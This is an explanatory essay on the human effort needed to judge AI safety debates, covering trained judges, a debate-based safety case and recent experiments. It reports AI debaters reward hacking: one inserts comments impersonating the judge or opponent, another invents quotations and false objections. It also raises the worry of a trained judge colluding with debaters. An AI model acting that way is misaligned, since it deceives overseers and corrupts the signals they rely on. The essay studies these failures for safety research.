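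In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, debates averaged 2.7 rounds and consultancies averaged 4.0. Debaters wrote more in each round, so the saving in reading was proportionally smaller than the saving in rounds. Multiplying the averages gives only about 11% less expert text in a debate than in a consultancy. Debates also needed 39% less quoted evidence, and revealed just 3.5% of the story.

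Michael and colleagues also penalized judges for extra rounds. A judge's score was log₂ p − 0.05t, where p is the judge's final probability for the right answer and t is the number of extra rounds. At 90% confidence, another round was worth the penalty if it raised the judge's confidence by two percentage points. The penalty didn't apply to debaters, because the researchers didn't want a debater who expected to lose to make worse arguments just to finish sooner.

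By this measure, many sessions weren't worth having. A judge who gave each answer 50% and stopped immediately would score −1. Debates between people averaged −0.89, but human consultancies averaged −1.24 and debates between copies of GPT-4 averaged −1.20. The GPT-4 debates also showed no clear gain in accuracy over GPT-4 consultancies. Judges chose the correct answer in 78% of the debates and 80% of the consultancies.

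Judges still stopped too soon. In a third of the debates they got wrong, they ended the debate after one round or immediately after changing their minds, so the debaters couldn't correct them. Michael and colleagues suggest that the effort of judging another round was an extra cost that their scoring hadn't included. A penalty per question adds to the judge's own reluctance to continue, so a developer who ignores that reluctance may set the penalty too high.

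In Khan and colleagues' experiment, judges who could question the debaters after each round were no more accurate than those who only read the finished transcript. If this holds for other tasks, a developer could save human time by consulting the judge only at the end.

The AI debaters in both experiments are now several generations old, so these accuracy figures are weak evidence about debates between current models. The judges also had no reason to hold strong views about obscure stories. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), human judges were right 70.1% of the time after debates about contested COVID-19 claims. The tasks are too different to attribute the whole gap to the judges' prior beliefs, but judges are probably more accurate when they start with no opinion.

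### Getting more from the judge's time

Answers are cheaper when debates end on simpler questions, but splitting a question further adds a level to the debate. In the sampling protocol by Li and colleagues, each extra level multiplies the number of runs by about four when the fractional block sensitivity is 4.

The extra level is worth adding if it raises agreement among experts from 60% to 75%, because the number of answers needed per question falls from 65 to 9. Raising agreement from 75% to 90% only reduces that number from 9 to 3, which is too little to justify the extra runs. This comparison leaves out systematic errors. If people are less likely to make them on parts of a question than on the whole, splitting the question might still be worthwhile.

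Asking more people works well when they make different mistakes. Khan and colleagues combined several verdicts on the same question and raised accuracy in debate from 88% to between 95% and 98%. Six verdicts with independent errors would have given nearly 99%, so the judges' errors were not far from independent. However, there were only 47 questions, so two percentage points is about one question. Some of the gain may also have come from differences in how well the debaters argued.

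Six verdicts at nine minutes each take nearly an hour, but not every question needs six. Judges in the same experiment were at least 75% confident on 65% of questions, and they were right on 94% of those. On the rest, they must have been right about 77% of the time. If a developer asked five more judges only about these less certain cases, each question would need fewer than three verdicts on average. This approach can miss errors when judges share a false belief, because the first judge may be confident and the developer then wouldn't ask any others.

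Better judges reduce the cost of every later debate. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, the two best judges were right in all 36 of the debates between people that they judged, and the better half of the judges were each right at least 90% of the time. Some common mistakes look fixable, such as missing a clear argument from the honest debater, which happened in 38% of the wrong verdicts. In 29%, the dishonest debater had appealed to a false intuition, a mistake that is harder to correct because other judges may share the intuition.

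Michael and colleagues told judges the right answer after each debate so they could learn from their mistakes. A developer can do this only for questions with known answers, and judges may not improve as much on questions without them. Khan and colleagues instead selected judges by how often they agreed with each other and how well they explained their decisions, which doesn't require known answers. This is a good way to remove careless judges, but when most people get a question wrong, it could also remove the few who get it right.

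## Replacing most human answers with a trained judge

Training can take a lot of human time even if each debate needs only one human answer. For example, 100,000 debates with one ten-minute answer each would take about 16,700 hours, or eight working years. If people judged only 2% of these debates and a model judged the rest, the human time would fall to about 333 hours, or roughly eight working weeks.

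Training might need far more than 100,000 debates. *AI safety by debate via regret minimization* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) treats debate as a game that two players repeat many times, so that luck matters less than in a single round. A player's regret is how much more it could have won, in hindsight, by always replacing one of its statements with another. The players choose from roughly 2¹⁷⁰⁰ possible statements, far too many to try, so the paper gives them an optimisation oracle, which stands for a powerful AI and finds the statement that would have done best against the opponent's past play. The oracle lets a player reduce its average regret with a manageable amount of computing.

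The main terms of the bound imply that about two million debates are enough to bring average regret below 0.1, if each debate's payoff is between 0 and 1. Real debaters might learn much faster than this worst case, but two million verdicts at ten minutes each would take about 160 working years. The theorem limits the players' computing time, not the judge's effort. It also assumes that the optimisation oracle has access to the rulings the judge would have made on statements nobody made, which in practice would require a model of the judge.

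### Training a model on human verdicts

Irving and colleagues proposed a trained judge in 2018, and a developer could build one by ordinary supervised learning. People first judge a few thousand debates. The developer then trains a model to predict from each transcript which winner the person chose, holding back some verdicts to measure how often the model agrees with people on debates it hasn't seen. If it agrees often enough, it supplies the reward for most later debates, while people continue to judge a sample.

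A first batch of 5,000 verdicts, at ten minutes each, would take people 833 hours and bring the total in the opening example to nearly 1,170 hours. That is still only 7% of the time people would need to judge every debate. But if training needs only 5,000 debates, the trained judge saves people no time.

The trained judge learns to predict human verdicts, including the wrong ones. If most experts overlook a certain kind of flaw, the judge will probably overlook it too, and it will also make mistakes of its own.

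### Why old labels stop working

A judge that agrees with people on almost every test debate can still be a bad source of reward. Suppose 1% of Alice's arguments use a trick, such as citing a textbook that doesn't exist, and the judge sides with her 90% of the time when she uses it, compared with 50% for her other arguments. The trick is so rare that it hardly affects the judge's test score.

Suppose each stage of training makes an argument more common in proportion to how often it wins. The odds that Alice uses the trick then grow by a factor of 1.8 per stage, and after ten stages she uses it in 78% of her arguments. Bob might learn to expose the trick before then, but only if his objections can change the judge's decision.

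The original verdicts can't correct this problem, because they contain almost no examples of the trick. The developer has to collect new verdicts on recent debates and retrain the judge. Training then rewards the debaters for exploiting whatever weakness remains, so the developer may have to repeat the process many times.

Spreading the human verdicts over many stages leaves few for each. The 2,000 verdicts in the opening example would allow 100 at each of 20 stages. If people and the judge normally disagree on 10% of debates, each batch will contain about ten disagreements, give or take three. A new trick that adds three more disagreements would be hard to notice from the count alone. Someone would have to read the disagreements and work out what they have in common.

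People should judge some debates chosen at random, as well as those on which the trained judge has low confidence. Selecting only low-confidence debates works for ordinary hard cases, but it misses successful tricks because they make the judge confident.

### What the safety case asks of human input

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* relies on a simulated human judge to train an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The argument requires a limited rate of systematic error both in people's own answers and in the simulation's predictions of those answers. If people are wrong on at most 3% of questions and the simulation gives a different answer from theirs on at most 2%, the simulated judge is wrong on at most 5%.

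Developers could run trial debates to gather evidence about people's errors. In mathematics, developers can compare verdicts with known answers, though people who judge mathematics well may do worse on other subjects. Where no answers are known, developers can check only whether the verdicts look reasonable and avoid familiar biases. The sketch does not specify an acceptable error rate, and it lists good human input among the parts of the argument likely to be hardest to secure.

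The main worry about the trained judge is that it might deliberately misrepresent human judgement, perhaps in collusion with the debaters. Since the judge doesn't have to be superhuman, the sketch suggests using capability tests to show that it couldn't deceive anyone this way.

Checking the simulation against people also takes time. To show with 95% confidence that it disagrees with them on less than 2% of questions, a developer needs about 149 comparisons with no disagreements, which requires 25 hours of human answers. The result applies only to the kind of questions in the sample. Repeating the check for 20 successive versions of the debaters would take nearly 500 hours, more than the 333 hours in the opening example.

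In this safety case, judging continues after the system goes into use. The developer uses debates to evaluate each of the agent's actions and regularly retrains the agent on the results. Each run lasts about 12 hours and replaces one or two weeks of human labour. If a run contained 10,000 actions and a person spent ten minutes judging each one, the judging would take about 1,670 hours. That is at least 20 times as long as the work the agent replaced, so the plan would make no economic sense without a simulated judge.

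### When debaters train against a fixed judge

The 2026 experiments with AI judges mostly use language models that were not trained on human debate verdicts, so they don't show how well a judge trained on such verdicts would imitate people. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) warns that language models probably replicate human judgement imperfectly, especially on subjective questions, where a judge's prior beliefs matter.

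Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested what debaters learn from a judge that never changes in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model's judgement supplies the reward. At Google DeepMind, they trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The judge voted eight times on each solution, and Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favour. The researchers used the correct answers to measure her accuracy, but not to reward her.

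When Alice trained alone, her reward kept rising while her accuracy peaked and then fell. This is **reward hacking**, raising the reward by exploiting errors in how it is assigned. Alice learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or Bob. About 90% of her solutions contained such comments 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The judge's weights hadn't changed, so testing it before Alice's training would not have revealed the problem.

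Adding Bob, another copy of the model, kept the judge's verdicts reliable for much longer. With debate, accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7% and then stayed near that level, compared with 72.6% for Alice alone. Rewarding Alice directly for correct answers gave 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between 72.6% and 77.3%.

But Bob exploited the judge too. In early runs without a word limit, he won almost every debate because the judge favoured long critiques. The researchers then tested limits of 50, 100 and 150 words, which prevented this but left Bob less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think debaters will probably hack the judge unless the rules restrict them. They also describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues in which accuracy rose but the critic increasingly misled the judge with false objections.

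Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its answers to fewer than 50 words. Bob began inventing quotations and falsely claiming that Alice had misread the question. Letting Alice reply made the judge more reliable, although she resorted to capital letters and accusations. These results point to a difficulty for the safety case, because a judge too weak to deceive anyone may also be easy for debaters to exploit.

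Training Bob to help the judge is also difficult. In a separate test, the researchers rewarded Bob for recognising whether Alice was right, and he learned to do this accurately. When they instead rewarded him for convincing the unchanged judge of the right verdict, he improved only slowly. In this case, training Bob to judge well was easier than training him to persuade a poor judge, but training him to judge required correct labels.

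A developer also needs labels to know when to stop training. Human labels can reveal a large fall in accuracy with fairly little work, but confirming a small gain takes far more. If people could label each solution correctly in ten minutes, detecting a fall from 75% to 65% would take about 330 labels, or 55 hours, at each of the two points compared. Confirming a gain as small as the one in this experiment, 74.7% against 72.6%, would take about 6,800 labels, or more than 1,100 hours, per point. Both figures assume a standard test with an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

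### When a critic helps a weaker judge

Elasky and colleagues studied the quality of a judge's labels in May 2026, without using the labels for training. A stronger model proposed a solution, a critic based on the same model agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model then judged whether the solution was right. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 abstract puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark. For comparison, the proposer also defended its solution without a critic.

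The researchers scored the judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. Debate raised this score on three of the five pairings:

| Debaters | Judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 |
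| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 (not significant) |

With a simpler prompt, the first gain fell to 7.3 points. In the three successful pairings, the share of incorrect solutions that the judges approved was 7 to 10 percentage points lower. This matters because approving an incorrect solution during training teaches the model to repeat it.

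Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Neither condition held in the other two pairings. A critic can make a judge less careful. Among the correct verdicts the researchers reviewed, gpt-oss-20B had done its own checking in 67–82% of cases without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one.

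A single critique gave almost all the benefit, and further rebuttals changed few verdicts. A developer could save computation by stopping after one critique, though rebuttals may still be useful in training. Elasky and colleagues recommend testing in advance whether the critic outperforms the judge and whether the judge will verify the critic's claims. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule. The test would also need human labels for tasks that no program can grade.

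### People and models on the same questions

Carro, Mester and colleagues compared human and AI judges in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026). Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of 100 factual questions about little-known developments in science and technology, such as supersonic passenger aircraft. Each side had three turns of at most 100 words. The researchers recruited 507 people for five experiments and arranged the groups so that about half the participants started with a false general belief about the topic.

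In the main experiment, judges chose an answer before and after reading a debate about it. The models in this table had no instructions about what to believe beforehand:

| Judge | Right before the debate | Right after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
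| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the changes for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma were statistically significant. People gained nothing from consultancy with a single AI adviser.

Most of the models were right far more often than the people, even after the debate. The models probably knew many of the facts already, so debate had little to add. For questions like these, a developer who only wants accurate labels would choose a model. The human result matters more for questions that no judge can answer alone, because it shows debate correcting mistaken beliefs.

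To test whether debate could correct models too, the researchers instructed some of them to hold true or false beliefs. Among judges with false beliefs, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 13.1% to 8.1% after debate, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. The test is imperfect because a model that keeps its false belief may just be following instructions.

Carro and colleagues also tested juries, which Voudouris had proposed as a remedy for judges' errors. Human groups that voted after the debate were right 62.5% of the time, up from 43.1% before it. Weighting the votes by confidence gave 65.3%, up from 45.8%. Discussion didn't improve accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2% among people who talked for up to ten minutes with a coordinator. When one person deliberated with two models, the person's accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which was not significant. Collecting votes separately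 therefore saves meeting time with no apparent loss of accuracy.

For AI juries, the mix of models mattered more than the number of judges. Expanding a panel from three judges to seven brought no significant improvement. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. Discussion helped only panels of seven drawn from different models with different personas, whose accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.3%. In panels of identical models, judges tended to adopt the majority view, and dissenters gave up right answers more often than wrong ones.

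Human verdicts as unreliable as these would make expensive training data. If errors are random, the information in a yes-or-no label grows roughly with (2p − 1)², where p is the chance that the label is right. A label from a judge who is right 57.6% of the time therefore carries about one twenty-fifth as much information as a label from a judge who is right 88% of the time, as people were in the 2024 experiment by Khan and colleagues. Keeping only confident verdicts helps somewhat. When Carro and colleagues kept only verdicts with a stated confidence of at least 85 out of 100, accuracy rose from 61.3% to 75.0%, but nearly three-quarters of the verdicts were discarded.

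### Buying accuracy with computation

A developer can also use more computation on each verdict. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *VeRA*, tested this in a side study with 195 proposed answers to 58 hard competition problems, where 58 of the answers were right and 137 were wrong. Only 55.1% of the answers that a single GPT-5.2 judge accepted were right (its precision).

The researchers then had five copies of GPT-5.2 check each answer in different ways and exchange arguments for up to five rounds. The system accepted an answer if at least three copies found that the evidence supported it. Precision rose to 92.5%, and the average number of wrong answers accepted per run fell from 24.7 to 3.0. The system still rejected 21 of the 58 right answers, down from 27.7 with the single judge.

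This differs from the debates in the theory because the copies vote on the answer themselves and none of them has to defend a false claim. The system also made up to 25 model calls per answer, compared with one for the single judge. The study had no single-judge system that used the same amount of computation, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the exchange of arguments.

The extra calls may still be worth the money. A run of 195 answers uses at most 4,680 of them, and they prevented about 28 errors, so avoiding each error took no more than about 165 calls. At a hypothetical two cents per call, each avoided error would cost at most about $3.30, much less than most experts would charge for ten minutes of work.

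### Does the cost disappear or move?

These results may mean that cheap model judges make limits on questions to humans less important. The side study by Cheng and colleagues and the three successful pairings in Elasky and colleagues' experiment support this reading. Kenton and colleagues also improved a model's mathematics through debate without a human verdict on any of its solutions.

The other reading is that the cost moves from judging debates to validating the judge. Kenton and colleagues' judge became unreliable even though the judge itself had not changed, and critics failed to help two of the five judges that Elasky and colleagues tested. Carro and colleagues found that the same debates made some models more accurate and others less accurate.

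In the main VeRA project, which generates new mathematics problems, an AI judge's good result on a small test was a poor guide to how much human checking new problems would need. The developers first tested the judge on 50 problems with human labels. Under the acceptance rule they chose, it wrongly accepted only one answer. They then used it to help screen new problems that were meant to be harder. When experts audited 2,299 problems that had passed the screening, they accepted only 75.4% at first. Some of the others were ambiguous or too easy, so the judge wasn't responsible for every failure.

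The case for using a trained judge is strongest where a program can check the answers, because a developer can then quickly find out whether the judge is failing. Debate is meant mainly for tasks without such a check, where validating the judge is likely to take most of the effort. Limiting what people are asked still helps with these tasks. If a debate ends in one short question instead of a long transcript, people need less time for each verdict they give to train or test the judge, and the debaters have less text with which to influence that verdict.

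None of the proofs covers a judge whose errors debaters can learn to exploit. Irving's proposal for handling systematic errors comes closest, but it requires a limit on how common those errors are, and training can make them more common.

If a developer replaces the human oracle with a trained judge, the theorems still hold, but they guarantee only that verdicts agree with the trained judge. The developer has to show separately that the judge agrees with people, using debates produced after the debaters have trained against it.
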